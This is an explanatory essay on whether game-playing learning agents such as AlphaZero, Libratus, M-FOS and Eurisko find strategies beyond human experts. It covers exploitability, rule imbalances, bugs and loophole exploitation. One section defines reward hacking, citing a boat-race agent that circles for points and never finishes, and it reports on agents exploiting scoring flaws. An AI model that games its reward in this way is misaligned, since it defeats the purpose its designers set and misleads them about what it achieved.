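# Whether learned agents that exploit game imbalances reveal strategies beyond human expert play

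## What counts as a game imbalance, an exploit and a strategy beyond expert play?

A learned agent is a computer program that learns to play a game through training instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Learned agents have beaten champions at Go and two-player poker, and they have also earned high scores in video games by doing things no designer wanted. Some of their wins included a move that experts took for a mistake. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol in which it placed one stone so strangely that players wondered whether its human operator had slipped. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, recalls that reaction.

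A winning agent may have found a good idea that generations of players missed. It may also have won through a bug, by reacting faster than a hand can move, or because its opponent happened to have a blind spot. The final score is the same in every case, so distinguishing them requires separate terms.

### How the agents learn

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward. In chess the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it comes only at the end of the game, so the training algorithm has to spread the credit for a result over all the moves that led to it. Training produces a policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation.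 A poker policy, for instance, might call with a pair of nines 70% of the time and fold the other 30%.

Plaat contrasts trial and error with learning from labelled examples, where the teacher limits what the pupil can learn. Trial and error has no such limit, which is a reason to think an agent could surpass expert play, but not evidence that a particular agent has. But without a teacher, only the reward distinguishes a good plan from an exploit during training.

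An agent also needs opponents, and self-play supplies them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. The simplest case is a Go program that plays both Black and White and learns from both sides. Many board-game agents add tree search, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Plaat puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47, far too many to search in full. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, uses a neural network to limit the search. The network's policy steers the search towards promising moves, and its estimate of the final result lets the search stop well before the end of the game (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

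### Imbalance, metagame, patch and exploit

An imbalance is a feature of a game's rules that makes some option much stronger than its designers intended. Lohn (2026) gives a toy example in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, where a fourth throw, dynamite, beats the other three. Both players should then throw dynamite every round, and every round is a draw. If dynamite instead loses to scissors but still beats rock and paper, paper never does better than dynamite. Players drop paper, and rock, scissors and dynamite form a three-way cycle with the same structure as the original game. So adding a powerful option doesn't always unbalance a game. An imbalance doesn't always ruin a game, either. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) examines unbalanced games in which every strategy still has some use, and suggests that in card games the imbalance encourages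 players to invent new decks.

Commercial game designers need a measurable definition of imbalance. Riot Games' */dev* (2019), a post on how the company adjusts characters in the online team game League of Legends, gives its thresholds. For the bottom 90 percent of players, a character was too strong if it won more than 54.5 percent of its games. That limit fell as far as 52.5 percent for characters that players often banned before the match. For professionals, the designers ignored win rates and considered a character too strong if teams picked or banned it in 90 percent of games under the current version. A character counted as too strong if it crossed the threshold in any one of four skill groups. Imbalance in this sense depends on who is playing, so an option that is ordinary when humans use it may be far too strong when an agent with perfect timing does.

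Developers usually address an imbalance with a patch, an official change to a video game's rules or numbers after release. According to a follow-up in Riot Games' */dev* series, patch 10.11 weakened a character called Graves because of data from top-level amateur play, before he came to dominate professional matches. Patches disturb the metagame, the set of strategies that players currently favour and prepare for. The metagame also affects how well a strategy works when the rules stay the same. For example, if most players bring aggressive decks to a card tournament, a defensive deck that beats them becomes more valuable. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) notes that players countering each other's strategies can rebalance a game without a patch, but that this process can also stall with one strategy dominant.

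An exploit is a way of winning or scoring that relies on an imbalance, a bug or a flaw in the scoring. Calling something an exploit also requires a judgement about intent, which can't be made from a win rate. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26. The training produced a list of strategies with a high chance of scoring, but a human expert still had to decide whether a given shot was an exploit or simply good hockey. The developers add that exploits are hard to define before someone has seen one.

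### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss (zero-sum games), game theory has an exact yardstick. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define its parts. The best response to a policy is the opposing policy that holds it to its lowest expected result. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Equilibrium play gives player $i$ a fixed expected result, the value of the game, written $v_i^*$, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that much on average against anybody. Another policy may do worse. Its worst-case shortfall is

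$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

where $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s policy, $b(\pi_i)$ is the best response to it, and $v_i$ is player $i$'s expected result when the two meet. Exploitability is the average of the shortfall over the two seats at the table:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)}{2}$$

Exploitability is how much more a player loses per game against the opponent best suited to beat them than they would under equilibrium play. Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' game values cancel, so the same number is also the average winnings of the two best responders. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, uses this average.

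Take ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The value of the game is 0. Someone who always throws rock loses every round to paper, so their exploitability is 1. Someone who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses to constant paper by 1/2 − 1/4, or 1/4 per round. Throwing each a third of the time brings the figure down to 0. (The always-rock player still has a perfect record against anyone who always throws scissors, while the equal-thirds player only breaks even.)

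Nobody can compute the best response in large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10^160 decision points. Researchers instead build or train an opponent against the fixed policy and report how much it wins, which is a lower bound on the best response's winnings. A winning opponent proves that the policy has a weakness, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it has none. Exploitability also distinguishes poorly between agents in games like chess. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, because an ideal opponent beats both. They propose also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning reply, which seems more informative for chess and Go.

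### Where an agent's advantage can come from

An unexpected win can have at least six sources, and they support very different conclusions.

| Source of the advantage | What a win from it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A strategic idea within the intended rules | The agent judges some position or plan better than its opponents do | That the idea survives every reply, or carries over to another game |
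| An imbalance in the rules | The game contains an option stronger than its designers meant | Skill at weighing options against each other, if one option wins by itself |
| A software bug | Training reached a corner of the program that testers had missed | Anything about strategy in the game that the rules describe |
| A flaw in the scoring | Points and the purpose of the game have come apart | That the agent can win the game at all |
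| A weakness of the particular opponent | This opponent has a gap | That the same play works against anyone else |
| An advantage of speed or information | Fast hands or a fuller view are worth a lot in this game | That the agent's plans are better than a human's |

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, as when an agent in a boat race circles for points and never finishes. Dharna and colleagues divide such cases into flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, which roughly match the scoring and bug rows above, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. In practice, correcting a flawed reward requires a new reward, while correcting a badly constrained environment requires a fix to the game.

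Advantages in speed and information are the hardest to classify. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways in which a contest between human and machine can be unfair. Two of them concern what each side can perceive and how quickly and precisely it can act. The others are practice time, prior knowledge, computing power, emotion and common sense, the last of which favours humans. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood person. That is true, but an unfair match can still reveal a new idea. They also observe that people treat deeper calculation or more knowledge as part of a human player's skill. An idea is still worth learning if an agent needed millions of practice games to find it, though an agent that wins on reflexes may have none to pass on.

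Developers can narrow the physical gap between agents and human players. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) delayed the agent's decisions by 230 milliseconds on average to match professional players' reaction time. Fuchs and colleagues let their hockey agent act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements. Developers can test the other sources of advantage in the same way, by fixing the bug, correcting the scoring, patching the overpowered option or changing the opponent, and then seeing how much of the advantage is left.

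### Four tests of "beyond expert play"

People who say that an agent has gone beyond expert play may mean any of four things:

1. The strategy wins against experts.
2. It is absent from expert practice and records.
3. It holds up against the best reply.
4. Experts who study it adopt it.

Winning is the easiest to check but the weakest evidence of soundness. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested leading poker programs against an opponent that looks only one action ahead but tracks exactly which cards the program might hold. Every program they tested, including two of the top three in that year's computer competition, proved more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Yet the top three had finished the competition within a few hundredths of a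 big blind per hand of each other. These programs were not playing human experts, but a program that beats experts can likewise be vulnerable to an opponent designed to exploit it. Conversely, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability cannot be exploited but only breaks even on average.

Novel moves are common even in professional Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and identifies the first move in each game that made its sequence unprecedented. In 99 percent of games, this happened by move 21. Before strong Go programs arrived, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on an index of quality that the researchers built from a Go program's estimates. Afterwards the gap shrank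 to about 0.09. Most moves missing from the record are therefore missing because they are bad or because nobody has played them yet.

An idea can also be missing from the records because experts knew it and rejected it. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, often bet many times the size of the pot. Weak players had always done that, and according to Noam Brown, one of the program's creators, good players avoided such bets for that reason. Libratus chose the right hands and moments for them, which was new. After the match, good players made these bets more often.

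Whether experts adopt a strategy depends partly on their temperament. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the negotiation board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players could probably raise their average results by copying one agent's all-or-nothing opening. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Experts can therefore leave a good strategy unused. They can also adopt one that has no lasting merit, since it may be popular only because it beats other recently popular strategies.

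Combining the tests is a stricter way to look for new knowledge. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to do this with AlphaZero's chess. The researchers extracted concepts from the program, checked them for novelty against human games, confirmed that another program could learn them, and gave examples to four of the world's leading grandmasters. All four improved on their earlier performance. This is good evidence that people can learn from the program, but weaker evidence of adoption, which would mean grandmasters choosing these ideas in their own tournament games.

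Even a strategy that passes all four tests may owe its success to a fault in the game. An overpowered character can beat experts, surprise them, leave them without a good reply and have every professional copying it within a week, until a patch removes its advantage. A trick that depends on inhuman reflexes may beat every expert and still fail the adoption test because nobody can copy it. The tests measure how far a strategy goes beyond expert play, so explaining why it works requires a separate look at the source of its advantage.

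## How does a learning agent find strategies that experts have missed?

A learned agent finds an unusual strategy the same way it finds an ordinary one. When a move scores better than the current policy predicted, training makes that move more likely. The procedure doesn't need to compare the move with what experts do.

### The training loop

AlphaZero is a good example because its procedure is short and works almost unchanged for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network's weights start out random, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats four steps:

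1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it simulates 800 continuations, counts how many of them went through each candidate move, and picks a move with probability proportional to those counts.
2. The rules score the finished game as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's counts, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
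4. The updated network plays the next games, on both sides of the board, so the opponent improves too.

The third step minimizes a single quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's probabilities for the moves and $\mathbf{p}$ holds the network's. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. For chess, the program played 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 specialized chips.

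Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network gives an odd-looking sacrifice a probability of 1%. The search tries it in a few simulations and reaches positions that look better than expected, so it tries the sacrifice more often, until the move has 10% of the visits. Training then moves the network's 1% towards 10%, and the next search that meets a similar position starts from the higher figure. If the program then loses those games, its estimate of the resulting positions drops and the sacrifice's probability falls again. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver calls these small steps "micro discoveries" and says that millions of them together can amount to a new idea.

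### What exploration and tree search add

A program can't score a move it never tries, so AlphaZero's training adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. For more variety, it also picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, instead of always taking the most visited one. As a result, many training games contain bad moves. In real matches, the program plays the most visited move.

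Tree search gives the network better moves to imitate than it would choose on its own. It also provides a training signal for every move, while the final result provides only one for the whole game, and it can find moves that look bad now but pay off several turns later. The search can be relatively small. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat without losing any of 100 games, examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to focus the search on the most promising lines.

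### Training with and without human games

The original AlphaGo learned from expert games before it began self-play, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules. An agent trained on expert games soon plays decently, but it also picks up the experts' biases, because a move that experts never play starts with a probability near zero and the search rarely visits it.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares the program's training with five centuries of recorded human chess. AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves as it trained, whereas human players widened theirs over time. The program began by giving White's 20 possible first moves equal weight, which gives an entropy (a measure of spread) of 4.32 bits. Over three separate training runs, this fell to about 3 bits or a little less. In human games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone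 opened by pushing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero's figures include leftover exploration noise, so only the directions of change can be compared with the human data, not the levels.

Learning from scratch also provides an independent check on human knowledge, which holds up fairly well. Silver and colleagues found that, during training, AlphaZero had come up with each of the 12 most popular openings in an online database of human games.

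An agent that learns from human data can still move away from human play through continued trial and error, provided it explores the alternatives. Dharna and colleagues point out that Meta's two Diplomacy programs learned a great deal from human play but still settled on strategies that experts considered too risky.

### A worked example: dynamite for one player

What the loop finds depends on the opponent. Lohn has a version of the dynamite game that is small enough to solve by hand, in which only one player, the holder, may throw dynamite. It beats rock and paper and loses to scissors. These are the holder's payoffs:

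| Holder throws | Against scissors | Against rock | Against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dynamite | −1 | 1 | 1 |

As in the version where both players have dynamite, the holder can drop paper. Let $s$, $r$ and $d$ be the probabilities of scissors, rock and dynamite. At equilibrium the holder earns the same amount, $v$, whichever throw the opponent chooses:

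$$r - d = v, \qquad d - s = v, \qquad s - r + d = v$$

Adding the three equations gives $d = 3v$, so $r = 4v$ and $s = 2v$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so $v = 1/9$. The holder should throw rock 4/9 of the time, dynamite 3/9 and scissors 2/9. The holder then wins one more round in nine than they lose, which is a 55.6% win rate if ties count as half a win.

The same method gives the opponent's best mix: scissors 4/9, paper 3/9 and rock 2/9. (Lohn's table appears to swap the last two. With the shares that way round, the holder could do better by always throwing rock.)

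Adding dynamite helps rock the most. In 81 rounds of the ordinary game, each throw wins 9 on average. When one player has dynamite, that player's rock wins 16, dynamite wins 15 and scissors wins 6. The threat of dynamite leads the opponent to throw scissors more often, and rock beats scissors. The player throws dynamite a third of the time, as often as paper in the ordinary game. A designer who looked only at how often players chose each option would see nothing strange about dynamite and might decide that rock was too strong. Lohn compares this to a basketball star who draws two defenders and so creates open shots for teammates.

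If the opponent hasn't adjusted and still throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, those three throws each earn 0 on average against it. Dynamite wins two-thirds of rounds and loses the rest, for an average of +1/3 per round, while the equilibrium mix would earn only 1/9. The best response is to throw dynamite every time, and a learner training against this opponent would drift towards that strategy.

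Of the 1/3 per round that constant dynamite earns, 1/9 comes from the imbalance, and the holder can secure that much against any opponent through equilibrium play. The other 2/9 comes from the opponent's habit and lasts only as long as the habit does. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, constant dynamite loses every round, which leaves the holder 10/9 per round below the equilibrium guarantee.

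Nobody can do this subtraction exactly in a game too big to solve, so an agent's high win rate against players who have never faced its strategy combines the two quantities.

### Why one opponent is not enough

Letting both sides learn doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the holder always throws dynamite, the opponent's best reply is scissors. The holder's best reply to scissors is rock, and the opponent's best reply to rock is paper. Dynamite is a best reply to paper, so the cycle can start again. Two learners that each respond to the other's latest policy can repeat this cycle indefinitely, even though each new policy seems better than the last.

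A population of opponents makes this kind of chasing less profitable, because a policy has to do well against old strategies as well as the newest one. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, measured the effect in repeated matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They first trained their agent against a mixture of copies, ordinary learners and near-constant players. Then they froze it, trained an exploiter solely to beat it, added the exploiter to the mixture and resumed training. Six rounds cut the agent's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, though a specialist opponent could still exploit it.

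AlphaZero trained by playing only against the latest version of its own network. Whether this works for other agents seems to depend on how much the game resembles rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another.

### Why expert communities miss good options

A learning agent finds strategies that experts have missed in large part by playing millions of games. By comparison, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* draws on a database of human games that holds 135 from the four centuries before 1800 and fewer than 11,000 from the nineteenth century. People played far more chess than they wrote down, but only those present could learn from an unrecorded game.

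Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran an experiment with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the +400 links. In five minutes of practice, a person could try six networks and a learning program could try 1,000. The program found the strategy, while one person out of 600 did in the groups without a program.

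Practice alone doesn't explain that difference, because the researchers designed the networks so that the best strategy went against people's reluctance to take a loss, which the program didn't share. The experiment didn't measure how much each factor contributed. The participants also weren't experts, and five minutes gave them far less experience than an expert gains over a career. Still, the experiment shows that a strategy can be easy to use and plainly better, yet very hard for people to find even when they are looking for it.

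The same experiment also tested whether teaching passes strategies from one generation of players to the next. Each group had five generations, and from the second onward, players saw average scores from the previous generation and chose one of its members to learn from. In the 15 groups that began with three programs among the eight players, 90% of second-generation players chose to copy a program, without knowing which players were programs. In 9 of these groups, people were still using the programs' strategy in the last generation, after the programs had gone, but it died out in the other six. In nearly all the human-only groups, people passed on the second-best strategy.

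When White plays the chess opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black can answer with the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly worse than the usual pawn move. It became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, took it up at the top level. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero could develop a preference for the Berlin soon after mastering the basics. But of four training runs, two put around 90% of their probability on the Berlin, and the other two put nearly as much on the old pawn move. The two replies are about equally good, and small accidents of training probably determined which one each run preferred. Experts were wrong to rank the Berlin lower, but an agent's strong preference for one move doesn't prove that the alternative is bad.

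Experts can also miss a strategy because of its reputation, as when good poker players left huge bets to bad players. The evidence here is weaker, since it rests on Noam Brown's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible. If weak players make a bet at the wrong moments, its terrible results are little evidence of what it would earn at the right ones. Brinkmann and colleagues' learners sensibly chose their teachers by average score, but anyone who learns that way will rarely pick up a good idea from a poor player.

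Finally, experts may know about an option but choose not to use it. Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Diplomacy players learn to avoid all-or-nothing openings as they gain experience, because waiting to see who is friendly gives steadier results. Dharna and colleagues connect this with psychological research on decisions under risk, in which people often use rules of thumb that give extra weight to the worst outcome. An agent that maximizes its average score has no reason to give that outcome extra weight.

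This isn't always an error on the human side. Take an opening that scores 100 half the time and 0 the other half, and another that always scores 45. The gamble has the higher average, but a player who needs 40 points to reach the next round should take the 45. If the agent's reward is the average score, the agent and the player are solving different problems, and "missed" is the wrong word for what the player did. (Brinkmann and colleagues' networks are a cleaner case in this respect, because the early losses led to a higher total and people avoided them anyway.)

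### Tit-for-tat and extortion without a teacher

If experts miss strategies for these reasons, an agent with no access to human play should sometimes find strategies that took people a long time to discover. Researchers have tested this in a very small game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always scores one point more in a single round, but in a long game the other player can retaliate. Tit-for-tat, a famous strategy, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

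Ordinary learning agents end up defecting. Each one treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, and against a fixed opponent who ignores your moves, defection is the best response. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed what the agent maximizes. Their method, LOLA, counts the reward the agent would get after the opponent's next learning step:

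$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

$V^1$ is the agent's expected reward, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two policies, and $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change the opponent is about to make to its policy. That change depends on how the agent plays, so the agent can steer it. Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection teaches the opponent to cooperate. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for the ordinary learners.

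LOLA had no examples of tit-for-tat to copy, but it had a lot of other help. A policy in this game is just five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The main version of LOLA could read the opponent's policy directly. The researchers had also built the idea of influencing the opponent into the learning rule, and that idea is already close to reciprocity.

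The result also depends on the game. LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner whose learning it can influence, and *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". This assumption works badly when two LOLA agents play Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and both lose 100 if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of −85.96 for each agent. An agent that had learned the general value of reciprocity would presumably have scored higher.

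Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, looks further ahead and doesn't need a model of how the opponent learns. It treats a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the agent chooses its policy for the next one and the opponent updates. The agent tries to maximize its total score over 100 such updates. Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 while the learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection. It did this by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternating between taking advantage of it and defecting outright.

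The more striking result came against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and worked out a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than full cooperation, by approximating a strategy called zero-determinant extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described such strategies only in 2012, after decades of research on the game. An extortioner plays so that the two players' average rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, satisfy

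$$r_1 + 2 = \chi\,(r_2 + 2), \qquad \chi > 1$$

whatever the other player does. The 2 is there because mutual defection pays −2. With $\chi = 3$, every point that the victim gains over mutual defection brings the extortioner three. The victim's best reply is still to cooperate, since the alternative is to get nothing extra at all.

Dharna and colleagues argue that with slightly different timing M-FOS would have made this discovery first, since it had no knowledge of the strategy and came at most a decade later. That seems right about the agent, because the strategy follows from the payoffs and the opponent's responses, and ordinary optimization found it without a human example. The rediscovery is also good evidence about the method, because the strategy had already been checked.

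I'd be more careful, though, about calling this a "discovery" in the sense that Press and Dyson made one. They proved that a family of strategies exists and explained why it works. M-FOS produced numbers that did well against one opponent, which the researchers had designed to give best replies. Against copies of itself, after a training schedule that began with ordinary learners, it arrived at something close to tit-for-tat instead. Lu and colleagues recognized extortion because they plotted the two players' payoffs, saw nearly a straight line and knew the 2012 result. Without that result, somebody would have had to notice the line and work out what it meant.

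To call a rediscovery "unaided", we also need to know what the agent had seen. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma earned more than tit-for-tat or extortion could have. But the model's training text very likely included discussions of both strategies, so this result is weaker evidence of independent discovery than M-FOS's, even though the play is stronger.

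More recent work has removed some of the help that LOLA and M-FOS received. In the small games, M-FOS could see the opponent's policy. After training, Lee and colleagues' agent sees only its own payoffs and the moves in its own games. Facing an ordinary learner, it raised the learner's cooperation from about half of rounds to 92.9%, while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent using its final policy from the first match onward, the learner cooperated just 14.1% of the time. The learner's cooperation therefore came from how the agent's policy changed over time. When paired with a copy of itself, the agent almost always cooperated by the end.

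The same approach did less well in Coin Game, a version of the dilemma in which players move around a grid collecting coins. The learned rule became ordinary trial-and-error learning, with no sign of steering the opponent, and the agent finished third out of five. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was the form of the rule, which could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down. If they are right, training could not have produced a rule of this form that steers the opponent.

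## Do agents find bugs and design flaws that players and designers missed?

Programs have been finding flaws in games since at least 1981, when Douglas Lenat of Stanford University won a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped design. Eurisko learned from thousands of simulated battles, though not by reinforcement learning. It stored its knowledge as written rules of thumb, changed them, and kept the ones that worked. Most of what it found was loopholes.

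### Eurisko's fleet

*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, describes a contest decided mostly by fleet design, because the battles involve few tactical decisions. Each entrant spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships, each with about 50 design settings, such as armour and engine size. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets, with one enormous gun per ship, thin armour and fairly high agility.

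Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules by hand and supplied a starting fleet of the usual kind. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. It changed the number, size or equipment of the ships and threw out any fleet that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several rules that could each explain the result.
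4. It checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.
5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next round of changes.

Lenat puts the computing time at 1,300 hours. Johnson (1984) gives a total of about 10,000 battles in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article based on interviews with Lenat. That works out at about eight minutes per battle, which is plausible. The changes were random at first, but after a while the program's rules favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour.

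The final fleet had 96 ships. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's listing of the whole fleet, 75 of them were identical missile ships of 11,100 tons, built inside hollowed-out asteroids because the rules made that kind of hull cheap. Several other oddities in the rules helped:

- **Armour:** A ship could carry enough plating to make energy weapons useless against it.
- **Missiles:** They weighed nothing, and launchers never ran out. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes to the tournament rules, calls this easily the game's greatest problem.
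- **Damage:** Hits knocked out weapons by type, so most of the ships carried a single laser whose only job was to absorb a hit.
- **Crew:** A crew hit cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before.
- **Repairs:** Damaged ships could withdraw and repair themselves as long as something held the front line.

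The repair rule mattered because of an accident in the simulations. One otherwise terrible fleet included a tiny, very agile lifeboat that the winning side couldn't hit, round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship in every fleet. It then searched for a counter, in case an opponent had the same idea, and found a slow, unarmoured ship with a huge, easily aimed gun that was nearly useless against anything except lifeboats.

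In a typical tournament battle, the enemy's 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. Each enemy ship was therefore about 14 times as deadly as each of Eurisko's. Eurisko still won, and a player called Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a Traveller forum, attributes this to Lanchester's law, a standard model of attrition. Suppose fleets of $A$ and $B$ ships fire at each other, each ship in the first fleet sinks enemies at rate $a$, and each ship in the second at rate $b$. Then

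$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

and the quantity $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger term wins. Numbers count as a square, while the quality of each ship counts only once. Lenat's figures for the first exchange give $a = 5/96$ and $b = 15/20$, so Eurisko's side has a strength of 480 and the enemy 300. An advantage of 4.8 to 1 in ships is worth a factor of 23, which is more than the enemy's guns could make up for.

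Most opponents gave up early, and one resigned without firing a shot. The last opponent was more dangerous because he had also chosen heavy armour and small weapons. Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko's side began to lose, it could leave its lifeboat at the front, repair everything else and restart the battle any number of times. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he read the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He credits the program with all the innovative designs and says that neither of them could have won alone. This is his own estimate, and there's no independent record of who did what. One contributor to Pete's thread suspects that the fleet's disposable fuel tanks were Lenat's idea. Another player there still considers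 the tanks an abuse of the rules.

### The 1982 rules and the second win

Housman's draft shows that the organisers were worried about games that had run for more than 400 turns without a result, and about armoured "rocks" with missiles, which had beaten the sleek warships that people expected to win. He proposed giving missiles a weight and each launcher a supply of ten, making sure that every ship could always be hit, and dropping repairs. Lenat confirms that the organisers banned repairs, which made the lifeboat almost worthless.

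Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. The previous year, that would have been too little time for Eurisko to settle on a fleet, but some of its rules of thumb were now general enough to apply under the new rules. One was that the right design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme, as with 96 ships out of a permitted 100. The new fleet was close to the opposite of the old one, and it also won. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, but they still had no big guns, even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

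The second win is stronger evidence that the program had learned something about the game, because the organisers had removed some of the loopholes behind the first. But it is much less well documented. Lenat's description is short, Pete searched for a listing of the 1982 fleet without finding one, and *Note to Self* reports another unsuccessful search.

### Did the win teach anything about naval war?

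A game has mechanics, which are its rules and numbers, and a theme, which is the story the rules are supposed to represent. If the Traveller rulebook had described beetles with stings instead of warships with missiles but kept every number the same, the same fleet would have won. On this view, Eurisko's win is a fact about a particular set of tables and isn't evidence about navies.

Lenat largely agreed. He wrote that Eurisko had found unrealistic loopholes and chance interactions between rules, and that little of what it found would apply to real ships. The crew rule is the clearest example, since a real navy doesn't lose 270 sailors when a number is rounded down. He didn't consider this a failure, because his aim was to win the tournament.

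One reply is that some of the mechanics resemble real ones. Pete thinks the core of the 1981 fleet was a legitimate use of Lanchester's law, which military analysts apply to real combat, and that only the lifeboat trick went too far. Another reply is that a naval professional has taken the result seriously. *Navy Fleet Design and the Lessons of (Science Fiction) the Trillion Credit* (2025), by the same hobbyist, reports that Phil Pournelle, a former US Navy commander, drew on Lenat's Traveller work in a 2020 talk about future fleets.

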